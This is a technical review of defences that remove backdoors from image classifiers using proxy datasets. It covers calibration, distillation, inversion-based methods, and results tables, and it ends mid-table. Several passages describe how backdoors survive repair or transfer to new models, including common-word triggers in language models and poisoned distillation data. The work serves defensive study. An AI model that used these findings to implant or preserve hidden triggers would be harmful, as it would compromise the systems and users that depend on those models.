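Moving from held-out to external data cost the methods different amounts of accuracy:

| Method | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| NPD | 3.5 |
| ANP | 6.3 |
| SAU | 6.9 |
| FST | 9.0 |
| FT-SAM | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3 |

NPD and ANP make limited changes to the model, while the other four methods retrain its weights. Wei and colleagues conclude that methods of the first type are "slightly less" sensitive to the proxy. Their cautious wording is fair, because NPD stands out but ANP beat SAU by only 0.6 points on a single attack.

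Because ANP doesn't retrain the weights, the loss must have come from removing or weakening neurons needed to classify CIFAR-10 images, presumably because they seemed dispensable or harmful on the external photographs. ANP's figures may also overstate how well it works. Wei, Liu and Zha point out that BackdoorBench, the benchmark software behind these experiments, lets researchers choose ANP's pruning threshold by searching on the test data, and they used a fixed threshold instead. A real defender can't run that search because it requires the trigger.

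It also matters which weights a method changes. When Wei, Liu and Zha applied D3 to one layer at a time, it weakened the backdoor whichever layer they chose, but accuracy held up best when they changed one of the last three of the ten layers they tried. Changing the middle layers reduced accuracy more, probably because those layers extract the features needed to classify clean images. They ran this test with familiar data. With a mismatched proxy, there would be even more reason to avoid changing the middle layers, though nobody seems to have tested that.

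### Guided Input Calibration

Wei and colleagues then tried to fix the proxy rather than the repair method. Guided Input Calibration (GIC) adjusts each proxy image until the victim recognises it more easily, and then passes the adjusted images to any repair method. It needs no original training images, because the victim itself serves as the guide to what they looked like. The objective is

$$\min_{g:\ \lVert g(x_i)-x_i\rVert_p\le\delta}\ \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_{aux}} \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

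$D_{aux}$ is the proxy dataset, $f$ is the victim model and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The function $g$ changes the images, and $\delta$ limits the size of the change. In the experiments, $g$ adds a separate pattern $\epsilon_i$ to each image, so $g(x_i)=x_i+\epsilon_i$.

For an external photograph of a frog, the procedure works like this:

1. Start with $\epsilon_i=0$ and keep the victim's weights fixed.
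2. Compute how each pixel affects the victim's loss on the correct label, "frog".
3. Change the pattern so as to lower that loss, without letting any pixel change by more than 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels.
4. Repeat for 100 steps.
5. Add the finished pattern to the photograph and use the result, still labelled "frog", in the repair.

Adversarial unlearning uses almost the same calculation with the sign reversed.

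Step 2 requires a correct label that the victim can output, so this form of GIC can't use unlabelled photographs or a proxy whose classes the victim doesn't have. Other methods avoid this restriction by using the victim's outputs as soft labels. That would not work here, because the victim's original outputs would already match the labels, leaving nothing to minimise.

On external data, GIC raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06% and lowered its ASR from 1.67% to 1.14%. With the other methods, accuracy rose to 86.99% for FT-SAM, 86.48% for ANP, 86.06% for NPD, 84.35% for FST and 83.98% for SAU. These gains closed between half and three quarters of the gap to held-out data, depending on the method. The choice of method also mattered less with GIC, because the difference in accuracy between the best and worst methods on external data fell from 8 points to 3.

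GIC also helped against attacks other than BadNets. When Wei and colleagues ran FT-SAM with external data against six attacks, GIC improved accuracy by 4.3 to 8.3 points. The ASR rose in five of the six cases, but never by more than 0.7 points.

### Two explanations for the gain

Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to closer alignment between the victim model's features for the adjusted images and its features for the training images. As evidence, they plot each image's features as a point on a plane. The external images lay apart from the training images before calibration and nearly coincided with them afterwards.

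Part of the gain probably comes from smaller weight changes rather than from correcting domain mismatch. After calibration, the victim model already classifies the proxy images with high confidence, so the loss is small, fine-tuning changes the weights less, and the model forgets less. GIC improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points even on held-out data, which came from the right source and had no domain mismatch to correct.

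If weaker training is part of the explanation, GIC should also preserve some backdoors. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that alignment reduces the shift that helps dislodge a backdoor, so the ASR may rise. The hardest test would be GIC with plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack, which survives fine-tuning on familiar data, but the main tables don't include it. They report GIC with plain fine-tuning only for BadNets, which is easy to remove. For the Blended attack, they report GIC only with FT-SAM, where the ASR went from 10.07% to 10.47%.

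### What the feature-distance theorem proves

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for alignment. Take a classifier with two classes that turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and scores it with a weight vector $W$. Let $M$ be the greatest length any feature vector can have. Suppose the victim assigns the calibrated image $g(x)$ and some training image $x'$ the same probability $p$ of belonging to the correct class. Then

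$$\lVert\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\rVert^2 \;\le\; 4M^2-\frac{4}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

As $p$ approaches its maximum, the right-hand side shrinks, and the calibrated image must have nearly the same features as the training image.

The theorem is correct, but it is more about geometry than calibration. Two images with the same probability have the same score, so their feature vectors have the same component along $W$ and can differ only in the part perpendicular to it. Neither vector can be longer than $M$, which limits the length of the perpendicular part. The bound comes from the case where the two perpendicular parts point in opposite directions.

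At $p=0.5$ the logarithm is zero and the bound says that the two vectors are at most $2M$ apart. That is true of any two vectors of length $M$ or less. To see how quickly the bound improves, write $r$ for the image's score as a fraction of the highest score the classifier could possibly give, $\lVert W\rVert M$. The greatest distance is then $2M\sqrt{1-r^2}$:

| Score as a fraction of the maximum ($r$) | Greatest possible distance |
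|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 M |
| 0.5 | 1.73 M |
| 0.9 | 0.87 M |
| 0.99 | 0.28 M |

A high predicted probability may not be enough. If the maximum score were 20, an image with a probability of 99.99% would have a score of about 9.2, or 46% of the maximum, and the bound would still allow a distance of 1.78M.

The proof also doesn't require $x'$ to be clean, and for the target class it may well be poisoned. With CIFAR-10, the victim trains on 47,500 images. In the attacks that change labels, 4,750 of them carry the trigger and the label "airplane", roughly as many as there are real airplanes. A calibrated photograph of an airplane could match the confidence of a real airplane or a poisoned image, and in the worst case the theorem would guarantee that it resembled the poisoned one.

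### Could calibration recreate the trigger?

The same problem can arise in practice. GIC searches for small changes to an image that increase the victim model's confidence in the correct label. When the correct label is the target class, adding the trigger does this very effectively. Fine-tuning on images changed this way would reinforce the backdoor.

The limit of 0.1 per pixel offers some protection, but how much depends on the attack. A white square needs large changes to a few pixels, so GIC can produce only a faint copy of it. The Blended trigger changes each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a half-strength copy would fit within the limit.

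Wei and colleagues address this objection with an experiment in their appendix, reporting that the calibrated images do not show the characteristics of poisoned data, even for attacks that alter images only slightly. The low ASRs after repair also suggest that GIC did not draw strong triggers on the airplanes. If it had, the Blended attack should have recovered by more than 0.4 points.

The small rises in ASR could still come from faint traces of the trigger or from the weaker training. A researcher could test which by leaving target-class images out of the calibration step and seeing whether the rises disappear. A defender couldn't use this as a precaution, because they don't know the target class.

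### Tiny ImageNet and the limits of calibration

For the other two benchmarks, Wei and colleagues tested FT-SAM with synthetic data. The German traffic signs of GTSRB gave good results, and Tiny ImageNet gave very poor ones:

| Victim's task | Attack | ACC without GIC | ACC with GIC | ASR without GIC | ASR with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | BadNets | 90.08 | 96.62 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 88.41 | 92.02 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
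| GTSRB | Input-aware | 93.42 | 96.04 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 15.39 | 39.62 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blended | 18.56 | 43.06 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Input-aware | 22.02 | 45.02 | 1.95 | 1.57 |

The GTSRB repairs would be usable for BadNets and the input-aware attack. Similar victim models in the D3 supplement had accuracies of 97.24% and 97.26%, respectively, before repair, so GIC came within about a point of both. The Blended victim model started at 98.58% and lost more than 6 points even with GIC.

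On Tiny ImageNet, GIC more than doubled the accuracy in every case, but accuracy stayed below 50%. The low ASRs there are weak evidence of a successful repair, because a model that has lost most of its ability to do its task may also have lost its response to the trigger. In the BadNets case without GIC, the model predicted the target class for triggered images less often than random guessing among 200 classes would.

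Several things make Tiny ImageNet harder, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It has 200 classes, compared with 43 and 10 in the other two datasets, so a 5% proxy contains 25 images per class, compared with 250 for CIFAR-10. The classes are also more alike, and the generated pictures may be worse. The result is a reason not to assume that success on CIFAR-10 will carry over to a task with many classes. Wei and colleagues say that GIC still needs a proxy with some similarity to the original data.

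### What average accuracy can hide

No direct replication of the study seems to have appeared by October 2026, and new methods still often assume matching data. For example, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes the defender has a small dataset from the victim's distribution. One exception is Yang and colleagues' work on vision-language models, which includes tests with three kinds of mismatched data.

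A follow-up on evaluation bears directly on the accuracy figures above. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured accuracy separately for each class before and after repair. For class $c$ they define the loss as

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\ A_c(f^{\text{pre}})-A_c(f^{\text{rep}})\big)$$

where $A_c$ is the accuracy on that class, $f^{\text{pre}}$ is the victim and $f^{\text{rep}}$ is the repaired model. The largest $D_c$ shows the worst damage to any one class.

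In one test, D3 removed an input-aware backdoor from a model trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but in each of three runs the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy. Gains in other classes offset this loss in the average. Even without such gains, a 25-point loss in one of 100 classes lowers the average by only a quarter of a point. The damaged classes were not always the attacker's target, and they changed with the method and the attack, so a defender can't know in advance which ones to check.

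Song and colleagues did not vary the source of the clean data. A mismatched proxy could plausibly make the problem worse, because some classes will differ more between the two sources than others. In the BadNets test, fine-tuning on external data reduced accuracy by 12 points more than fine-tuning on held-out data. That average could mean that all ten classes lost 12 more points, or that two lost 60 more and the other eight lost no more. For the company with the traffic-sign classifier, the second outcome would be much worse if one of those two classes were the stop sign. The company can check for this without knowing the trigger, but it needs some correctly labelled images of every class from its own cars' cameras.

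## Experiments with unlabelled images from other sources

The proxies in the previous section all had correct labels from the victim model's classes. In 2022, Pang and colleagues tried to repair backdoored models without any labels, using images that might show things the model has no class for. Most of their repairs worked with little loss of accuracy, but the backdoor remained largely intact in two combinations of attack and proxy.

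### Copy, reset and retrain

The method is a form of distillation in which the victim is the teacher and the student has the same architecture. These experiments use ResNet-18, which has eight blocks of layers.

1. Copy the victim's weights into the student.
2. Replace a random share of the student's weights with fresh random values. The share is 1% in the first layer and the first two blocks, 3% in the next two blocks, 9% in the two after that and 27% in the last two. In the final layer, which outputs the class scores, it is 10%.
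3. Show a batch of proxy images to both networks.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its class probabilities move closer to the victim's, which stay fixed.
5. Repeat for 100 passes through the proxy, then keep the student and discard the victim.

Step 2 resets about a fifth of all the weights, because the later blocks are the largest. Without this step the loss would start at zero.

The loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

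$$L(\theta_s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p^t_T(x)\,\big\|\,p^s_T(x)\big)\Big],\qquad p_T[k]=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

$D$ is the proxy dataset, $\theta_s$ are the student's weights, and $p^t_T$ and $p^s_T$ are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when these probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Each network computes a raw score $z_k$ for class $k$, and the formula on the right turns these scores into probabilities. A higher temperature $T$ spreads the probabilities more evenly. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 87%, 12% and 2% when $T=1$, but 51%, 31% and 19% when $T=4$. The less likely classes therefore have more influence on the student's training at a higher temperature.

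The loss doesn't use correct labels, so the proxy's classes don't have to match the victim's. If the proxy includes a photograph of a teapot, a victim trained on CIFAR-10 has no class for it but still outputs ten probabilities, perhaps 40% "frog", 25% "bird" and small amounts for the rest. These probabilities reflect how the victim responds to smooth, rounded shapes, even though they are useless as a description of the photograph, and the student can learn to respond in the same way.

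### Does the reset have to grow with depth?

Pang and colleagues increase the share with depth because early layers detect simple features that the whole network relies on. They compared three ways of resetting the same total number of weights, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images as the proxy:

| How the reset share changes with depth | Mean ASR | Mean ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Decreases | 2.11 | 86.30 |
| Stays the same | 3.87 | 91.39 |
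| Increases | 3.74 | 91.59 |

Resetting more of the early layers removed slightly more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The increasing share did only slightly better than the uniform one, so the exact schedule probably matters less than leaving most of the early weights alone. This comparison used only in-distribution images. Proxy images from another source might make the early layers even harder to rebuild.

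### Results on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues trained 14 victims for each of six attacks, with different random seeds and target classes, and averaged the results. They repaired the victims with four proxies: 2,500 CIFAR-10 images that the victims had not trained on, 2,500 traffic-sign photographs from GTSRB, 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, and Tiny-ImageNet++, the varied 20,000-image collection described earlier.

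The table gives ASR in per cent, with mean accuracy in the last row:

| Attack | Before repair | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 | 3.00 | 11.30 | 4.47 | 3.03 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 4.90 | 6.68 | 61.75 | 11.87 |
| Input-aware | 91.35 | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Label-consistent | 99.55 | 1.81 | 3.49 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| SIG | 95.09 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 14.58 | 17.79 |
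| WaNet | 97.15 | 9.86 | 83.89 | 7.62 | 22.60 |
| Mean ASR | 97.18 | 3.74 | 17.99 | 15.32 | 9.71 |
| Mean ACC | 92.74 | 91.59 | 82.59 | 91.06 | 91.99 |

Distillation on unlabelled everyday photographs from Tiny ImageNet lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, whereas fine-tuning on labelled ImageNet photographs of the right ten classes lowered it by about 15 points in the study by Wei and colleagues. The victim models and repair methods differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that using the victim's own outputs as targets protects accuracy better than using correct labels. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards classifying the new photographs well, while distillation trains it only to keep behaving as before.

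Using traffic signs as the proxy lowered accuracy by about 10 points. They contain few of the textures and shapes that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the student had little chance to relearn what the reset had destroyed. This agrees with the linear example, where a student recovers only the features that vary in the proxy. Tiny ImageNet is an easier test because, like CIFAR-10, it contains many kinds of animals and vehicles.

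The mean ASRs are misleading because a single attack can dominate them. GTSRB's mean of 17.99% comes mostly from WaNet, whose ASR was still 83.89% after removal. Across the other five attacks the mean is 4.8%. Tiny ImageNet's mean depends just as heavily on Blended, and is 6.0% without it. No proxy was consistently better or worse at removing backdoors, since GTSRB's traffic signs failed against WaNet but removed Blended almost completely.

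Pang and colleagues suggest that the plain circles and triangles of traffic signs evoke the victim's response to WaNet's warping. They also suggest that removing Blended, whose trigger is random noise, takes more natural images. They did not test either explanation.

The study used proxy images from other sources only on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. It repaired GTSRB models only with GTSRB images, so it doesn't show whether everyday photographs could repair a traffic-sign classifier.

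### Variety or quantity?

Tiny-ImageNet++ had the lowest mean ASR of the three foreign proxies, which Pang and colleagues attribute to its "large size and diversity". They report sampling 2,500 images from GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, but give no sample size for Tiny-ImageNet++ in this comparison. If they used the whole set, it had eight times as many images as the other two, so its lower ASR could be due to the number of images, their variety, or both.

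The improvement over Tiny ImageNet also comes entirely from one attack, Blended, whose ASR fell from 61.75% to 11.87%. ASR rose by 3 points for SIG and 15 for WaNet. Without Blended, the mean ASR is 9.3% for Tiny-ImageNet++ and 6.0% for Tiny ImageNet. The larger, more varied set is a safer choice against Blended but not against every attack.

In a separate experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of variety by fixing the proxy at 2,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet++ and changing how many classes those images came from. With more classes and fewer images of each, ASR tended to fall, while accuracy stayed about the same. Their explanation is that a varied set covers more kinds of input and is more likely to include some that resemble the original training data.

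This is the better evidence for variety, because the number of images was constant. So a company collecting 2,000 photographs for a repair would probably do better to take a few pictures of many subjects than many pictures of a few.

### When more images make the repair worse

Pang and colleagues tested proxy datasets of 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 images. In most cases, using more images raised accuracy and lowered ASR. But with Tiny ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet++, using more images raised the ASR of Blended, SIG and WaNet.

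The triggers in all three attacks are slight changes across the whole image. The researchers suggest that some photographs downloaded from the internet contain faint noise resembling these triggers, so a larger sample would include more such photographs, and the student could learn part of the backdoor from them. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't look for these photographs or repeat the repair without them.

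The results with CIFAR-10's own images suggest that noise in photographs from other sources isn't the whole explanation. Doubling that proxy from 2,500 to 5,000 images raised the ASR of WaNet from 9.86% to 16.67%. It also raised the ASR of the other two attacks, but only very slightly, from 0.91% to 1.18% for SIG and from 4.90% to 5.10% for Blended. On GTSRB, doubling the in-distribution proxy also raised SIG's ASR, from 1.59% to 6.31%.

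The rise may instead have come from longer training. Every repair ran for 100 passes through the proxy, so doubling the images also doubled the number of training steps. With more steps, the student could have matched finer details of the victim's outputs, including any faint traces of the backdoor. Repeating the test with a fixed number of steps would show whether the extra images or the extra training caused the rise.

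The size test also casts doubt on the explanation that removing the Blended trigger takes more natural images, because its ASR rose as the proxy grew. Tiny-ImageNet++ probably did so much better against Blended because of its variety, though the size test stopped at 5,000 images and the full set has 20,000.

### Soft and hard labels

Distillation can also use hard labels, meaning only the class that the victim considers most likely. For the teapot above, the hard label would be "frog". Pang and colleagues compared the two kinds of target:

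| Proxy | Labels | Mean ASR | Mean ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 3.74 | 91.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 2.77 | 90.50 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Soft | 15.32 | 91.06 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Hard | 16.53 | 88.77 |

Soft labels preserved accuracy better than hard labels, and the advantage was larger for the foreign proxy. The victim's most likely class is usually correct for CIFAR-10 images, so a hard label discards little useful information. When a photograph shows something the victim has no class for, the hard label is arbitrary, and more of the useful information is in the other probabilities.

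Soft labels did not clearly remove more of the backdoor than hard labels. Their mean ASR was lower on Tiny ImageNet because of one attack, Blended, whose ASR fell to 61.75% with soft labels and 69.48% with hard ones. The other five attacks averaged about 6% with either type of label. Hard labels worked better against WaNet with both proxies, leaving an ASR of 3.16% instead of 9.86% with CIFAR-10 images and 4.59% instead of 7.62% with Tiny ImageNet.

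A victim's outputs can carry some of the backdoor even on clean images. When the share of training data poisoned with BadNets increased from 10% to 20%, the ASR after repair rose from 3.0% to 19.3%, even with a CIFAR-10 proxy. Pang and colleagues think that heavy poisoning biases the victim towards the target class in general, and that the student inherits this bias. In a version of the attack that sends different classes to different targets, the ASR at 20% poisoning was only 9.9%, which fits their explanation.

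### Students that inherit the backdoor from clean images

A different experiment a year later produced much worse results. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied the case where a user wants a smaller version of a downloaded model but doesn't have its training data. The student is a separate, smaller network that starts with none of the downloaded model's weights, so it can only acquire a backdoor through that model's outputs.

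They trained CIFAR-10 victim models with ten different backdoors. When they distilled these models into students using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, no backdoor transferred successfully, and the highest student attack success rate (ASR) in their main comparison was 17.8%. They then tried three distillation methods that need no original data. Two generate artificial images, and the third uses 10,000 small patches cut from a single large photograph. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten backdoors transferred to the student with an ASR above 90%.

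The patches matter most to a defender with a proxy dataset, because they came from a real photograph and were made without the victim. Although none of the patches contained either trigger, a BadNets backdoor with a grid pattern passed to the student with an ASR of 99.6%. Trojan WM, whose trigger is a watermark spread across the image, reached 100%.

The two backdoored students reached clean accuracies of 79.8% and 82.3%, higher than the 74.6% and 77.5% of students distilled from the same victims on real CIFAR-10 images. A user who tested only clean accuracy would have preferred the backdoored students.

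Hong and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs can activate the same neurons as the trigger. The victim model classifies ordinary CIFAR-10 images with high confidence, but an odd patch may not resemble any class, and the model's outputs may shift towards the target class. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the victim's outputs on triggered images from its outputs on clean ones, and applied it to the victim's outputs on the patches. The classifier flagged three to four times as many patches for Trojan WM, which transferred, as for a nearly invisible trigger that did not.

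That supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only two attacks, which also differ in other ways. The same test gave no clear result for generated images. The researchers also didn't remove the flagged patches to see whether the backdoor still transferred, which would have given stronger evidence on whether those patches were responsible.

### Why did foreign images work in one study and fail in the other?

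The results seem backwards at first. The students in the 2022 study lost most of their backdoors even though they kept about 80% of the victim's weights, while those in the 2023 study acquired backdoors without inheriting any weights.

Variety may explain much of the difference. Patches from one photograph are far less varied than thousands of photographs of different things, and Pang and colleagues found that ASR tended to rise as variety fell. Their least varied proxy, GTSRB, also left the highest ASR for BadNets, but this was 11.30%, far below 99.6%.

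The student's starting point may also matter. A student that keeps most of the victim's weights already has useful features and only has to repair them. A new network must learn the whole task from the victim's outputs on strange inputs, and it trained on the patches for 500 passes instead of 100. If those outputs favour the target class whenever something trigger-like appears, the new network has to learn that pattern to match them, and the longer training gives it more opportunity to do so. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this remains a guess.

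### A remedy for suspicious images

Hong and colleagues also proposed a defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), which has two parts. The first reduces the influence of proxy images that seem to activate the backdoor, and works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the victim and shuffle the order of the channels in its last few convolutional layers. Channels are the separate feature maps that a layer produces.
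2. Show each proxy image to the original and the shuffled copy.
3. If both give the same class, treat the image as suspicious.
4. Give suspicious images less weight in the distillation loss.

Recognising an ordinary object depends on many channels, so shuffling them usually changes the answer. A backdoor often depends on a few very strong channels, and its effect can survive the shuffle. In one example, a score based on this idea separated triggered images from clean ones almost perfectly. For a collected proxy, the loss becomes

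$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(1-\phi(x)+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\phi(x)\big)\,D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $T(x)$ and $S_\theta(x)$ are the outputs of the victim model and the student model, and $\phi(x)$ is 1 for a suspicious image and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=10$, for instance, a suspicious image would count a tenth as much as the others. Suspicious images stay in the training set because dropping them could leave too few images and cause overfitting.

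Shuffling can miss a trigger, so the second part works on the student near the end of training:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\big(S_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

This closely resembles the adversarial unlearning in I-BAU, with $\epsilon$ limiting the size of the pattern $\delta$. But it compares the student's outputs with and without the pattern, so it doesn't need correct labels. ABD uses one or both parts, depending on whether a suitable shuffle exists and how much accuracy the user will give up.

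With the patches as the proxy, ABD reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.6% to 14.5% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Against Trojan WM it reduced the ASR from 100% to 21.8%, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 62.3%. Neither result would be good enough for a model that recognises stop signs. Hong and colleagues argue that some loss is unavoidable, because it is hard to distinguish task features from backdoor features without data from the original distribution.

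The second part could in principle use Pang and colleagues' method, which needs only unlabelled images. The method might help more with Blended than with WaNet, because it searches for a fixed pattern.

### What later distillation studies add

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports distillation as a defence against ordinary triggers, but shows more clearly than earlier work that its success depends on the trigger being rare in the proxy dataset. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that six earlier language-model backdoors mostly failed to transfer to students distilled on clean data, while backdoors with triggers made of common words did.

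Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found the same split in image classifiers trained on the full ImageNet dataset. They used clean images to distill backdoored models into new, smaller networks. The attack success rate (ASR) of four conventional backdoors, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet, fell from at least 96% in the original model to below 1% in the distilled one. A backdoor tied to patterns that already occur in many clean images survived distillation with an ASR of 95% to 99%.

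They then tested this second kind of backdoor with different distillation data. With photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, the student's ASR was 100%. With computer-rendered images, it was at least 94%, although clean accuracy fell to about 15%. A proxy from another source therefore does not protect against the backdoor if it contains the same common patterns, and the backdoor can transfer even when most of the useful task does not.

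A subset of 50 ImageNet classes also passed the backdoor to the student if it included the target class. Without that class, the attack success rate fell to zero. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the images that carried the backdoor, but the student may simply never have learned to output a class missing from its training data. Either way, a defender can't repair a model by leaving out the target class without knowing which class it is and accepting that the model will no longer predict it.

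Soft labels look riskier in these newer studies. Lee and colleagues trained their students on a mixture of the victim's outputs and ordinary labels. Reducing the weight on the victim's outputs from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the student's ASR from 94.83% to 52.51% for one version of their backdoor, but the ASR stayed above 93% for the other.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found a much larger difference in language models. Their victim models refused at least 99% of requests containing a trigger made of common words. Students trained to match the victim's full output probabilities on Dolly, a public set of instructions, refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered requests. Students trained only on the text of the victim's responses to the same instructions refused at most 3%.

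This doesn't contradict the image results, where soft and hard labels removed backdoors about equally well. Mansurov and colleagues report the trigger that transferred best, and their students began as clean models, so the experiment measures how a backdoor spreads rather than how to remove one. But the extra information in soft labels, which protects accuracy when the proxy comes from another source, can also transfer the backdoor if the proxy contains parts of the trigger. A defender who suspects this could try hard labels, at a loss of perhaps 2 points of accuracy.

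An attacker could also manipulate the victim's outputs on foreign images. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the 2023 study) examined models trained to give misleading outputs outside their own domain. Students distilled from these models learned less of the real task and more of the misleading behaviour, which could include a backdoor. The team improved the results by filtering out images whose predictions were unusually hard to change with small perturbations. They worked with generated images, but the same kind of training could undermine any repair that relies on the victim's outputs for foreign photographs.

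An attacker can also use the proxy dataset to insert a backdoor. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed that poisoned distillation images can give a student a strong backdoor even when the teacher is clean. Unlabelled photographs are easy to collect from the web, but a company that uses thousands of them from unknown sources to remove one backdoor could introduce another.

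## Experiments with proxy images generated from the victim

A defender can also train an image generator on foreign photographs, then search its output for pictures that the victim confidently assigns to a chosen class. Researchers first studied this search, called model inversion, as a privacy attack, because it can show what a model's secret training data looked like. Chen and colleagues used it to turn a loosely matched public dataset into a closer proxy, with a label for every image.

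### How model inversion works

The simplest method starts from random pixels and changes them to minimise the victim's loss on a chosen class. DeepInspect, an early defence, made its proxy images this way. The results usually look like noise, because a classifier will assign many meaningless patterns to a class with high confidence. When Chen and colleagues repaired traffic-sign classifiers with such images, average accuracy fell to 63%.

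A later technique, GMI, searches only among pictures that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can draw. A GAN has two parts. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator $D$ learns to score real images higher than generated ones. With both parts already trained, GMI looks for

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\ L\big(f(G(z)),\,y\big)-D(G(z))$$

The first term is low when the victim $f$ assigns the image to class $y$, and the second is low when the image looks real. The search changes only $z$.

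Chen and colleagues trained a generator on Chinese traffic signs to repair victims trained on the German signs of GTSRB. For victims trained on PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. For CIFAR-10 they used STL-10, a set of everyday photographs. The search doesn't need the public set's labels, since each generated image takes the label $y$ used to find it. Guided Input Calibration adjusts existing photographs and needs a correct label for each.

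### Why realistic images are not enough

StyleGAN, a better generator, produced almost perfect images of German traffic signs. But when the researchers used these images with I-BAU, the adversarial unlearning method, the average ASR after repair was more than ten times as high as with real training images, and it varied widely between runs. They traced the problem to two kinds of instability.

Some generated images are too sensitive to small changes in their pixels. I-BAU searches for a pattern that changes the victim's answers, starting from no pattern at all. If a faint, meaningless pattern is enough to change them, the search can stop there and never reach the trigger. The patterns it found had an average size of 41.4 with real images, but only 32.2 with GMI images and 35.7 with StyleGAN images. The remedy is a loss that rewards stable outputs:

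$$L_{dp}(z,\delta)=-\cos\big(f(G(z)),\ f(G(z)+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern added to the image, and the cosine is 1 when the victim's raw class scores with and without the pattern point in the same direction.

The other instability concerns the victim's weights. Generated images often have larger gradients than the victim's own training images, and repairing with them makes the model forget its task. The second loss therefore measures the gradient at the victim's weights $\theta$:

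$$L_{mp}(z)=\big\lVert\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),y\big)\big\rVert_1$$

Small gradients can leave the backdoor in place during plain fine-tuning, as happened with the seen data in Wei and colleagues' study. I-BAU avoids this by adding its own damaging pattern to the images, which raises the loss again.

### The FRED procedure

The method of Chen and colleagues, called FRED, adds both losses to the GMI objective. For each class it works as follows:

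1. Draw a batch of random latent vectors and set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Adjust the latent vectors provisionally, so that the victim's outputs change less when $\delta$ is added.
3. Change $\delta$ so that it disturbs the outputs of those provisional images more.
4. Go back to the latent vectors from before step 2 and update them using all four losses and the new $\delta$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 4,500 rounds in the experiments, and label the final images with the class.

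The same $\delta$ applies to the whole batch because I-BAU will also search for one pattern that works on every image.

In an early test, the input-stability loss reduced ASR more than the weight-stability loss did, but it left accuracy lower. As the weight on input stability rose from 10 to 1,000, ASR after repair fell from 27% to 2%, but accuracy stayed between 72% and 82%. With weight stability alone, accuracy was 94% to 97%, but ASR never fell below 37%.

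A second test, on a Trojan square backdoor in GTSRB and a Trojan watermark in a face classifier, gave a less tidy result:

| Losses added to GMI | Traffic signs, ACC / ASR | Faces, ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.52 / 10.06 | 70.52 / 26.06 |
| Weight stability ($L_{mp}$) | 92.70 / 8.63 | 72.32 / 3.25 |
| Input stability ($L_{dp}$) | 89.32 / 8.25 | 70.61 / 1.63 |
| Both | 94.49 / 5.90 | 83.53 / 2.88 |

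Weight stability again helped accuracy more, and input stability was slightly more effective against the backdoor, though each loss alone lowered ASR by a similar amount. On faces, neither loss alone improved accuracy by more than 2 points, but the two together improved it by 13, so a defender should probably use both.

### Results on traffic signs

Chen and colleagues then compared several proxies, using I-BAU for every repair. The generated sets and the clean original set each had 20 images per class, or 860 in total. The foreign set contained all the Chinese signs, labelled by the victim. The table shows ACC / ASR in per cent for five of the eight attacks, and the last row gives the mean of all eight. The Smooth attack adds a pattern without sharp edges.

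| Attack | Before repair | Clean original images | Foreign images | GMI | FRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
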